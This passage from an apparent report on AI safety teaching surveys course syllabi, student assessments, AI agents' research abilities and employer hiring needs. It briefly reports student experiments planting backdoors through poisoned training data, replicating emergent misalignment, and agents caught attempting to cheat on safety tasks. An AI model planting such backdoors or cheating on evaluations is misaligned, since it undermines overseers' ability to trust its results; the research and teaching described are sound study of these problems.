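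Henderson's reading list covers catastrophic risk mainly through a primer on liability for large-scale damage and an optional study of AI-assisted biological attacks. A student could finish the course knowing AI law well but little about how researchers argue about loss of control. A student who followed the casebook might understand those arguments but know little AI law.

### AI ethics courses

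Ethics courses often raise different questions from safety courses about the same behaviour. In *How to make a moral agent*, a Stanford course in computer science and philosophy, Moore and Gottlieb (2026) ask who is to blame when ChatGPT tells a lie, and whether it is bad to lie to ChatGPT. Students in a safety course would be more likely to measure how often the model lies and look for ways to make it stop.

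The best recent evidence on American-style ethics courses is *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026), a paper for the American Society for Engineering Education. Hooper sorted 285 topics from 24 AI ethics syllabi dated 2023 to 2025. Current uses of AI and their problems, such as biased algorithms or predictive policing, accounted for 127 topics. Another 93 concerned practical principles such as fairness and security, and 56 covered foundations such as ethical theory. Only nine, or 3%, concerned the more distant future, such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Environmental effects also came up in only nine topics.

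That 3% doesn't measure how much safety is taught, because a lecture on security or on a chatbot's harmful advice would count as practical or current, even though many safety courses cover both topics. Hooper also found the syllabi through Google, mostly at research-intensive universities, and relied on one main coder, whose decisions a second scholar checked.

Ordinary computing courses cover ethics much less. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) reviewed 3,395 computing syllabi from highly ranked Indian engineering institutions. Only 75 (2.21%) contained substantial material on AI ethics. Of those 75 courses, 60% covered the subject in one session, another 20% covered it in two, and about 7% were devoted to it entirely.

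Privacy and data governance were the most common topics, appearing in 42% of the 75 courses, followed by accountability and policy at 32%. Safety and robustness appeared in 12 courses (16%), or about one in 280 syllabi in the whole collection. None of the 75 courses documented an assessment specifically on AI ethics.

The 2.21% figure may overstate the gap for students, because the total includes courses in every area of computing. If one compulsory course in a degree covers ethics, every student on that degree is taught some ethics, even if the other 30 courses never mention it. Mittal and colleagues also relied on what universities publish, and fewer than half of the 100 institutions they targeted had detailed curricula on their official websites. Still, they found one private institution with a degree in AI and machine learning that listed no ethics content.

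*More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020), an American study by Garrett, Beard and Fiesler from before ChatGPT, examined 31 standalone AI ethics courses. It found bias in 87% of them, automation and robots in 71%, and the future of AI in 26%. That 26% can't be compared directly with Hooper's 3%, because the first is a share of courses and the second a share of topics. Hooper's nine topics on the future of AI could have come from as many as nine of the 24 syllabi, or 38%, so the two studies can't show whether the subject became more or less common in ethics teaching.

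### Present harms or catastrophic risk

Teachers disagree about how to divide the time between harms that AI already causes and catastrophes it might cause later. Open Casebook puts the potentially existential risks first and compares its students to emergency planners. Stanford's CS120 includes a lecture on "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". According to the course page, white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and the instructors deliberately chose work by a wider range of scholars.

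Present harms are easier to teach well than possible catastrophes, because students can check arguments against court records, data and the accounts of people who were harmed. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on assumptions about systems that nobody has built, so a class may end up debating which assumptions feel plausible. But a university that waited for a documented catastrophe before teaching about it would prepare students too late. Students heading for policy work also need practice at making decisions with incomplete evidence.

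Teaching techniques avoids some of this disagreement, because the same lesson can apply to current and future systems. Learning why reward models encourage flattery, for example, helps a student understand both today's chatbots and how a more capable system might come to pursue the wrong goal. But instructors still have to decide how to use limited hours. The Fields Institute lists no week on bias or privacy, and the ethics syllabi that Hooper studied rarely cover long-term risks. A student who wants to study both will probably need two courses, or one as broad as Stanford's governance course.

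### Whether to assign sceptics

Persily and colleagues introduce the disagreement on the first day. Students read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses human abilities, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did. A third reading sets out the unresolved debates. Later classes also pair contrasting readings. One assigns an article predicting a "white-collar bloodbath" and another in which the head of the chipmaker Nvidia forecasts more jobs. The last class includes a case for basing AI policy on scientific evidence and a paper on the pitfalls of doing so.

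Harvard's 2025 reading on recursive self-improvement was less balanced. Barak listed four works to read before class, all of which model or forecast how AI might accelerate its own progress or the economy's. *The Case Against the Singularity* appeared only as a further resource. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant reported a fairly strong desire among students for more encouragement to challenge contested claims.

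The main argument for assigning critics is that newcomers can't otherwise tell an established result from an instructor's best guess. This matters most when nearly all the readings come from one research community, because its members may leave their shared assumptions unstated. The main argument against is that time is short, and a weak objection isn't worth an hour just because someone famous made it. Instructors can meet both concerns by choosing critics for the quality of their arguments. They also need to replace sceptical readings often. *The Case Against the Singularity* dates from 2020, and by 2025 the same writer was arguing in another essay that people keep underestimating how fast AI improves. Both essays were on Barak's list.

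### Ties to AI companies

Barak works part-time at OpenAI while teaching at Harvard, and the course page discloses this as a potential conflict of interest. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak acknowledged that OpenAI speakers were easier to get and that OpenAI's methods were more familiar to him. One reader replied that other programmes had found speakers from across the field and suggested sending more cold emails. In response, Barak listed seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI.

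Those seven widened the range of employers more than the range of viewpoints. Of the ten guests named on the 2025 schedule, eight worked at AI companies, four of them at OpenAI, and the other two came from independent groups that research AI safety. In Harvard's official evaluations (2025), one student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and thought that putting lectures on YouTube had discouraged controversy. Others praised the variety of views, and one said the course had covered safety "from many different angles". Both opinions may be accurate, since people who work on AI safety in industry can still disagree about a great deal.

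Readers of *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* argued about the same problem. One pointed out that OpenAI openly aims to build AI capable of recursive self-improvement, called this extremely dangerous, and feared that such courses would dismiss the danger. The course gave recursive self-improvement a session in both years, but a schedule can't show whether anyone questioned the company's plans. Another reader thought the tie was acceptable if the instructor told students that working for a leading AI company is controversial. That reader worried more that computer science departments rarely select people with stronger concerns about AI to teach.

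The autumn 2026 guests came from a wider range of backgrounds. Windows on Theory lists the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of *AI 2027*.

Companies can also support a course without supplying its teacher. In *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI*, a course at the University of California, San Diego, Wang (2025) thanks the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to its model-training tool, and states that sponsors do not influence grading or content. Such gifts ease the shortage of computing power, but they may affect what students practise, because students will tend to choose projects that suit the free tool.

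A philanthropic funder worried about catastrophe could narrow a course as much as a company could, by favouring syllabuses that treat the case for that concern as settled. In a comment under the Harvard teaching assistant's post, a grantmaker who appears to work for Coefficient Giving, which also funds MIT's student group, said they might help with administrative costs for academics who wanted to run a version of the seminar. Open Casebook credits the Legal Priorities Project with encouraging its plan, and its listed goals include increasing the number of early-career professionals working on AI safety.

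## How are students assessed, and what do the results show?

AI safety courses grade students on replications, research projects, essays, presentations and sometimes attendance. Staff at Harvard and at a Japanese university have published unusually full accounts of their assignments and results. Students at both rated the teaching highly, but the staff didn't measure how much the students' skills improved. Finished coursework has also become weaker evidence of what a student can do, because AI coding agents can now write and run programs with little help.

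### What each assessment can show

| Assessment | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The student can get an experiment to work and check the result | Whether the student could choose a question worth asking |
| Open research project | The student can narrow down a question and design a test | Which group member did what |
| Paper debate | The student can find weak points in a published argument | Whether the student could run an experiment |
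| Essay or memo | The student can weigh evidence and make a recommendation | Whether an official could act on it |
| Presentation | The student can explain the work and answer questions about it | Whether the code and data are sound |
| Attendance | The student turned up | Whether the student learned anything |

In a paper debate, one student defends a published result and another attacks it. The attacker has to look for missing controls and overstated conclusions, which a student writing a summary can skip. But a confident speaker can win with the weaker argument.

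Many courses combine several assessments. In 2024, Stanford's CS120 had weekly quizzes, a final project worth a third of the grade, and two peer reviews worth a tenth. The quizzes check whether students have done the reading. Peer review gives them practice at judging other people's evidence, which is a large part of an auditor's work.

A group project in Stanford's *Equity and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* is closer still to professional practice. In winter 2025 students attacked AI models by hand and ran automated tests on them, the kinds of evaluation that many policy proposals would require of developers. A grader can see whether a group ran the tests properly, but students who follow a prescribed method don't have to decide what to test a model for.

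### The Harvard course

Harvard's seminar used replication both to select students and to grade them. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. Around half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students.

Applicants first had to replicate a version of emergent misalignment, in which the effects of bad training on a narrow task spread to unrelated subjects. They received code and instructions, and could claim back up to $40 of computing costs, according to *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. Staff chose students based on their homework, interest and background, so the students were already able and motivated when the class began.

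For the midterm, students recreated one of five suggested papers and added a small open-ended twist. The final assignment was a five-to-ten-page paper and a poster, and most students worked in groups of two to four. They could extend a known result or attempt something more original. Each group wrote a one-page proposal and met with a teaching assistant.

Barak reimbursed computing costs of up to about $50 per group for the midterm and $500 for the final project, though most groups used much less. Even if each of the roughly 23 final projects had cost the full $500, the total would have been about $11,500, or $165 per student. Staff time may be harder for other universities to find. The course had four teaching assistants as well as Barak, and the head teaching assistant reported spending a lot of time on it.

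The head teaching assistant thought the structure worked. The compulsory meetings made students prepare, and the midterm helped them find partners for the final project. Few students seemed to read each other's one-page proposals, so these were useful mainly for making groups write something down. The assistant was less sure about a long list of suggested projects, which took a lot of effort to compile and supplied only about five of the final topics.

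Next time, the assistant would start the final projects before November, publish the grading criteria earlier and give credit for the optional weekly presentations, in which students reported experiments related to the lecture. The assistant also doubted that the course would have gone as well with only undergraduates, because it relied on students wanting to learn and put less emphasis on grades.

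The projects in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) were ambitious. One group trained 175 copies of a small model to measure how much poisoned data is needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. About 3.6% was enough in half the cases. Another group had five models draft legal complaints and found that between 5% and over 30% of the case law they cited was invented. These are real research outputs, but they come from selected students, many of whom already had research experience. Group work also makes individual skill hard to judge, and one project lists eight authors.

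### What the Harvard students said

Harvard sent its official questionnaire to 65 students. Of these, 44 answered at least part of it, but only 35 rated the course overall. Twenty-three called it excellent and five called it very good. The average rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. The course staff ran a second questionnaire, which 21 of 69 students answered. The head teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarise the replies, and the summary gives common themes but not how many students held each view.

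Students were least happy with the feedback on their work. It scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average, and nine of the 32 who answered called it fair or unsatisfactory. One student reported "barely any feedback", while another found it thorough and helpful.

Several students complained that staff announced the final project too late and changed requirements or deadlines at short notice. Announcements, readings and assignments were spread over several websites. One group did not know how closely its midterm results had to match the original paper and had to ask shortly before the deadline.

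Others wanted more technical work, and some asked for problem sets or more small projects. One warned future students, "Don't expect to learn more ML [machine learning]". Students spent an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class, and ten of 32 found it easy or very easy.

The questionnaire also included a question on whether the assignments had helped students develop research skills for a possible dissertation, and 24 of the 29 who answered gave one of the top two ratings. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring skill, but it records only what students believed about themselves. On a separate question, 18 of 32 said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so". The share among all 65 students could be anywhere from 28% to 78%, depending on how those who did not answer would have responded. Plans also often change.

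### A replication, step by step

The emergent misalignment experiment shows what a replication involves. Suppose a student takes a small, well-behaved model and trains it further on several thousand examples of bad medical advice. The student then asks the original and the retrained model the same eight questions on unrelated subjects, 25 times each, for 200 answers per model. Another language model labels each answer as harmful or harmless. It labels 40 of the retrained model's answers harmful (20%), compared with two of the original's (1%). The student plots both percentages next to the published result.

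The student hands in the code, the training settings, all 400 answers, the chart and a short report. A grader can recalculate the percentages from the raw answers in minutes, then read 20 or 30 answers to check whether the labels make sense. For example, the labelling model may have labelled nonsense answers as harmful.

The grader can also check how widely the effect spread. The 200 answers come from only eight questions, so the margin of error on the 20% is probably larger than the 5.5 percentage points that independent answers would give (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200)). If 25 of the 40 harmful answers were to a single question, the student has much weaker evidence of a general change than the 20% suggests.

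A third check is whether the student included the right comparison. Any extra training might make a model less safe, so the student should also train another copy on good medical advice. If that copy gives harmful answers 15% of the time, the bad advice explains little of the effect.

Even capable people leave out control experiments. Tennant, Timm and colleagues replicated emergent misalignment and tried to reverse it during the final week of ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers. A reader pointed out that further training on ordinary text unrelated to AI might have reversed it just as well, by making the model forget its bad training. A grader could raise the same objection without running any code.

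A careful student can also fail to reproduce a result. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a post on a personal blog, describes a failed attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment in a coding model using the original paper's exact settings, and argues that the failure was informative. If a grader only rewards reproducing the published figure, a student who gets a result like this has a reason to hide it or keep changing settings until the numbers match.

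In Stanford's interpretability course, staff check whether students have replicated a key figure and whether a classmate could follow the code and explanation, according to *CS 221M Final Project Description*. Groups bring a working figure to class in week 7 for feedback from other students. At the final poster session, instructors walk around asking questions, which helps to show who understands the work.

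Harvard also required a "meaningful spin-off". Many safety papers come with public code, so a student could run it and get the right figure without understanding the experiment. The head teaching assistant wanted assignments that were hard to do and easy to verify. A recreated figure is easy to check, and the spin-off requires students to go beyond the published code.

One Harvard project shows what a good spin-off can add. Anthropic had reported that its models could sometimes detect and name a concept researchers had inserted into their internal state. The students reproduced this on a small open model, which succeeded 20% of the time. They then changed the prompts and found the ability was fragile, but the model could judge with up to 70% accuracy how strongly a concept had been inserted. The students could not have found that answer in the original paper, so they had to design the test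 and interpret the result themselves.

### What coding agents can do

Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected more ambitious projects in return. In autumn 2025, the head teaching assistant thought replication with a spin-off was still a decent test, but that AI tools might eventually make it too easy. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI tools already make much of this work too easy.

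Agents can now handle most replications that come with code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 such tasks from computing, medicine and social science. The best agent solved all of them, and the next four solved 97.4%. In a small randomised experiment, people working with an agent finished in about half the time. Harvard's entry task also came with code, so it would probably be a much weaker test of applicants today.

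*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the harder task of reproducing the central result of each of 100 recent machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers with code, data and trained models available, 27% of those without trained models, and 15% of those without code. The study did not include the strongest models on the market, so a student with a better agent could probably reproduce more of the results.

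The agents' most common mistake was to write a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Graders can look for this mistake in students' work by asking them what they checked as they worked.

Withholding the original code may not stop coding agents from completing a replication assignment either. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had agents replicate four papers without the original code. All 12 attempts passed the study's checks, and the agents matched all 158 results they had set out to reproduce. But the agents chose those results and the rules for what counted as a match, and both varied between attempts. Instructors who set such assignments should therefore fix the target and the allowed margin in advance, as Salunkhe and colleagues did.

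Agents can also do the original part. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including flattery and deception. In one run, an agent made more than 150 attempts to reduce deception in a small model, each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, according to Anthropic's technical account. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for a similar chip, the attempts would cost about $150 in total, plus the cost of running the agent. A Harvard group could probably have afforded that on its $500 budget.

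The agents outscored 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise methods. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Even so, a student asked to raise a model's score on a safety test could now leave most of the work to an agent. Anthropic's monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, so a student who hands in an agent's results without checking them may be handing in results obtained by cheating.

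Designing experiments is a better test of research ability than writing code, but agents are improving at both. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and had the same coding agent carry out their instructions. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems were fixed in advance and had clear scores, so the study didn't test whether models can choose a problem worth solving.

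Agents seem weaker at choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five cheap experiments and predicted the results, but they were worse at judging their own proposals. An assignment could therefore ask students to propose several experiments, choose one, and write down a prediction before running it. The grader would mark the reasons for the choice as well as the outcome. Students could still ask an AI to write those reasons, so the grader would also need to question the students in person.

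### What students learn when AI helps

Students who use AI can hand in better work and remember less of it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 people who had AI help with 26 who did not. The group with AI help averaged 0.89 on the coding tasks, against 0.69 for the other group. But in a later quiz, 41% of the group with AI help could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the other group. Remembering a line is a narrow test, and a researcher can look code up, but a student who can't remember any of it will struggle to explain why an experiment worked.

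AI can also help people learn, depending on how they use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed engineering material and then took a test without AI. Students who used AI with a structured guide scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, a large gain. Those who used AI without the guide scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group.

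Some universities are changing their assessments in response. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, reports that a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments if the main assessment bars it. The study also found that AI-free tests help distinguish between different ways of practising with AI. A safety course could follow the committee's advice by letting students use AI agents to build a replication, then having them criticise an unfamiliar experiment under supervision, without AI.

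At Brown University, instructors and classmates review students' conversations with coding agents as well as their code, according to Brown's *Agentic Studio*. The conversations can show whether a student noticed a suspicious result or accepted it. But reviewing them takes time, and Harvard's students already wanted more feedback than they got.

### A course without coding

Phan and colleagues taught the seven-week Japanese course to 35 students in seven groups and assigned no programming. Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, a midterm presentation for 30%, and a final presentation and report for 50%. For the midterm, each group picked a real type of AI failure, such as a chatbot inventing facts, and sketched a way to test for it. In the final report, students had to identify who might be harmed, choose evaluation methods, define success and justify a remedy.

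These assignments are closer to planning an audit than to carrying one out. They require students to think about evidence before working with a model, which is useful practice for people who can't program. But a convincing plan can still fail in practice, and the students never had to test theirs. Removing code from a course also doesn't stop students from using AI to do the work, since a chatbot can draft a risk analysis too.

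Teamwork counted for 80% of the grade, and students needed just over 60% to pass. Students with perfect attendance could therefore pass with a group mark just above 50%, even if they had contributed little. Phan and colleagues noticed that a few students took little part in discussions.

At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered an anonymous survey, and 16 of them (84.2%) were satisfied. The other 16 students didn't reply, so the share of the whole class that was satisfied could be anywhere from 46% (16 of 35) to 91% (32 of 35). The same calculation for Harvard puts the share who would call the course very good or excellent between 43% and 89%. These ranges are too wide to show which course students liked more, and the surveys also asked different questions.

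Sixteen of the 19 also said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety, while two said they had not achieved it at all. In the comments, some students asked for coding or short demonstrations, and some wanted fewer guest lectures. Phan and colleagues plan to add brief instructor demonstrations.

One group later turned its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. This is stronger evidence of ability than a satisfaction score because reviewers outside the course accepted the work. But only one of the seven groups did this, and Phan and colleagues do not report how much research experience its members already had or how much help they received.

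### The missing before-and-after test

A search of research papers posted since 2025 found no AI safety course that had tested students' skills before and after teaching. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quiz students before and after their course or have the final reports graded blind, though they hope to add before-and-after checks. Neither their survey nor Harvard's followed students after the course ended.

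Some related courses have compared students at the start and end, mostly by asking them to rate themselves. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) surveyed students' confidence in weeks 1 and 13, with no comparison group. In one of the courses studied in *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), 11 students rated themselves much better at evaluating AI-generated code by the end. Another course covered different subjects in its first and last surveys, so their results can't be used to calculate a gain.

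A direct test would take fairly little work. An instructor could write short descriptions of two safety experiments, A and B, and plant ten flaws in each. Half the class would look for the flaws in A before the course and in B afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse. If the first group improved from four flaws to seven and the second from five to six, the average improvement would be two flaws. B is easier than A by one flaw in this example, so if everyone had taken A first, the measured improvement would have been three.

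Every student in Harvard's course completed the same entry task, but the later assignments were different and mostly done in groups, so they don't measure how much each student improved. A similar individual task at the end would have measured this better. Because Harvard had many more applicants than places, it could also have admitted some at random and given the final task to those it turned away, for comparison.

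## What do employers say applicants lack?

AI safety employers say they struggle most to find people who can do good work with little supervision. They also report shortages of senior researchers, managers and security specialists. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and small surveys by organisations that train or advise job-seekers, and much of it concerns people well past their first job.

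### Who answered

The most detailed account comes from MATS, which runs a fellowship that pairs new researchers with senior mentors. In late 2025 its staff interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many people held each view.

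80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises replies from 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI. The short newsletter omits the questions and the number of people who gave each answer. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is based on conversations with more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications, mostly at organisations with fewer than 50 staff. BlueDot, which teaches online courses, combined their answers into sample profiles of the people the managers want. The fourth source, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (April 2026), reviews about three years of published material and adds five interviews with senior operations staff.

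These sources overlap. The review cites both MATS and BlueDot, and Ryan Kidd, who guided the MATS report, gave feedback on it. The other three organisations did not name the people they asked, so the same manager could have answered all three.

All three also have something to promote. BlueDot's article ends by inviting readers to take its free 30-hour course, 80,000 Hours offers careers advice, and MATS proposes changes to programmes like its own and asks for donations. Although they have good reason to find out what employers want, they have little incentive to report that applicants need no further training.

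### Too few supervisors

According to MATS, many talented junior researchers are entering the field, but few senior people can supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even if the organisation has money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can contribute almost immediately.

Employers have reason to prefer independence to raw output when supervision time limits their hiring more than money does. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision. One kind of candidate produces ten units of useful work a week but needs five hours of help, while another produces six units and needs one hour. The researcher could supervise two people of the first kind, who would produce 20 units in total, or ten of the second, who would produce 60. If the organisation could afford only two hires, the first kind would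 be better, producing 20 units rather than 12.

In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. A new hire has to be good enough to justify the extra management, and preferably able to take some of it on. MATS also found that internal headcount rules prevented some large organisations from hiring more staff, even though they had room for them.

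Employers may be responsible for part of the shortage. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why a field that calls for more people rejects so many with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board and wrote up its survey, replied that applicants often lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that organisations may be unable to manage more staff. Nick answered that any employer with 300 good applicants will pick whoever needs the least help, and argued that a field that was really in a hurry would spend more on managers and training.

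Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for universities. If employers have ten jobs and 300 capable applicants, better teaching mostly changes who gets them. It creates an eleventh job only if graduates need less supervision or eventually become supervisors.

### Why references count for more than grades

Employers who can't risk a mistake want to know how an applicant behaves when a project goes badly, but grades mostly measure how well a student did on tasks that someone else chose. MATS reports that employers learn more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

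Employers give university references little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Suppose one applicant in five is strong, and a professor praises 95% of strong students and 90% of the others. The professor's praise raises the chance that an applicant is strong only from 20% to 21%. Now suppose a mentor gives the top rating to 60% of strong people and 10% of the others. That rating raises the chance from 20% to 60%. An employer can estimate this only if they know how the mentor has rated other people.

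The volume of applications makes personal knowledge even more valuable. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It reports that one job received 670 applications. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

But relying on references favours people who already know someone. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. A very capable student at a university with no safety researchers could still answer them badly. The career changers in that paper mostly came forward after an earlier article by the same writers, so people frustrated with hiring may be over-represented.

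### Technical skills

MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Suppose two students run experiments that find no effect. One runs ten more versions, while the other works out that the test was too weak to detect an effect and either designs a better one or drops the question. The second student has shown some research taste, but an employer who sees only the finished papers may not be able to tell. Employers also don't always define what they are looking for. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one person who matched candidates to jobs had to screen for "taste" without an agreed description of it.

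MATS's interviewees also wanted people who could quickly find their way around a large shared codebase and coordinate with other teams. A student's experiment may be a few hundred lines of code that nobody else will use, whereas a company's code is the work of many engineers, and a careless change can break a part the newcomer has never seen. The interviewees also wanted people who could judge how long code needs to last. A script that will run once can be untidy, but a tool that colleagues will use for a year needs tests and clear instructions.

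Some jobs at AI companies require experience that is hard to get at a university. MATS distinguishes research roles, which test new safety ideas, from implementation roles, which build those ideas into products. In an implementation role, for instance, an engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly fill these roles with their own engineers, who already know the systems.

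AI coding tools haven't removed the need for engineering skill. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get more out of these tools because they notice badly designed code and ask for corrections, while juniors often accept it and leave colleagues with code that needs rewriting. MATS did not measure this difference.

MATS doesn't list information security among the technical gaps, but job advertisements suggest strong demand for it. Information security means protecting systems and data, including AI models, from theft and tampering. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which has the same author as the April review, analyses vacancies that one job board listed over three years. Of the 645 vacancies at AI companies, 48.7% had a security label and 37.1% had a research label.

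The number of job advertisements measures demand rather than shortage, because a common job may attract plenty of qualified applicants. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security. Many computing departments already teach security, so a student could combine those courses with a safety seminar. How long the demand will last is uncertain, since AI systems are changing security work too.

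### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, sorts technical staff into three rough types, based on 31 anonymous interviews that MATS held in early 2024. The interviewees included senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders. The paper notes that experienced people often fit more than one type.

| Type | Main strength | How employers recognise one | Demand in 2024 |
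|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next | Papers, code and timed programming tests | High at almost every kind of technical organisation |
| Connector | Links theory to experiments and starts new lines of research | Weeks of conversation with several experts | Low, except for people with a strong record |
| Amplifier | Knows enough of the research to manage people and projects well | Management experience | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff |

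Suppose a team wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes. A Connector might develop a new theory of when models would hide them and work out how to test it. An Iterator would run the tests, notice that the effect disappears with longer prompts, and have the next experiment ready that afternoon. An Amplifier would keep five such projects on schedule and make sure the teams shared their results with each other.

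Small organisations had little use for more Connectors in 2024 because most had been founded to pursue one person's idea. Academics valued Connectors more than companies did. One interviewee complained that the field had many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

In the 2025 interviews, MATS found that employers still wanted Iterators most but expected this to change as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd instead expected Amplifiers to be the most sought after within a year or two, because AI reduces the technical skill needed to contribute, which would make management the main constraint.

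Neither forecast has much of a track record. yams and colleagues found that interviewees' predictions in 2024 did not consistently point in the same direction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the newer report's author replied that MATS had not formally checked, but thought the three types were still useful.

### Managers and operations staff

For roles outside research, employers most often say they lack people who can run things. 80,000 Hours lists chiefs of staff, who take on some of a leader's work, among the hardest people to find, along with Mandarin speakers, people with policy experience and European citizens who know the field.

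Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run training programmes, go further and say that a shortage of generalists is the field's tightest constraint. They report that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants. They base this on their own experience and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and they used the same article to launch a programme for generalists.

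Kairos and Constellation's figures seem to conflict with MATS's account of hard-to-fill research jobs. This may be partly because an applicant can meet a research job's basic requirements and still need more supervision than the employer can provide. The employers also differ, since Kairos and Constellation mainly described non-profits and think tanks, while MATS also interviewed people at AI companies.

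People disagree about how much programme managers need to know about AI safety. Finance and legal staff can usually come from other fields, but Kairos and Constellation argue that programme managers need to know AI safety well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. A reader who does similar work at a think tank replied that a good manager could learn enough in two or three weeks. One of the article's authors, giving a personal view, answered that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week and tend to get them wrong without a good understanding of the field, which can take months to acquire.

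*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organisation's work trials, in which candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and showing independent judgement. This suggests employers should test these abilities directly, though it is a single anecdote.

New graduates are unlikely to fill the senior posts, but 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* reports that many organisations promote early-career staff because they can't find experienced managers who understand the field. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience from a candidate who could make decisions as the organisation's leaders would. A graduate who has studied AI safety and run a large student group might therefore be able to enter the field through a junior operations job.

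### Is one to three years enough?

80,000 Hours is more encouraging than MATS about inexperienced applicants. Several of its respondents said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI to be hired. But they excluded technical research jobs, which are the main subject of MATS's report. A communications specialist with two years' experience and a short course could therefore be a good candidate even if a new graduate with the same course would struggle to get a research job.

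The two accounts are also about different things. The 80,000 Hours respondents described how much AI knowledge a person needs on top of other skills, whereas MATS's interviewees described how independently a researcher must work. BlueDot's hiring managers fall somewhere between the two. They would accept people without years in AI safety but wanted a strong record elsewhere, which could be a few impressive projects.

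*AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which takes vacancies directly from employers' hiring systems, found that only 11 of 69 job advertisements specified a minimum number of years of experience. The median minimum among those 11 was four years, and hardly any asked for two or fewer. Eleven is a small sample, and employers may be more likely to state a minimum when they want someone senior.

Newer evidence is more favourable to early-career people. Kairos (2026) estimates that its most promising participants now begin to contribute within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, as more people leave university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. The estimate covers only these participants, such as roughly the top tenth of those in its research programme, SPAR. Kairos also supports university groups, so it has an interest in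 showing that early-career training works quickly.

Competition has grown. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many of the additional applications were weak, but Kairos reports that the number of strong applicants also rose.

### What universities could adopt

The employers MATS interviewed suggested several changes to training, mostly for fellowships. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer, because a three-month project often doesn't show whether someone can work independently or just works well under close supervision. Universities have an advantage because a thesis can last a year. A supervisor could help a student closely at first, then step back and record how the student chooses the next experiment and when they ask for help.

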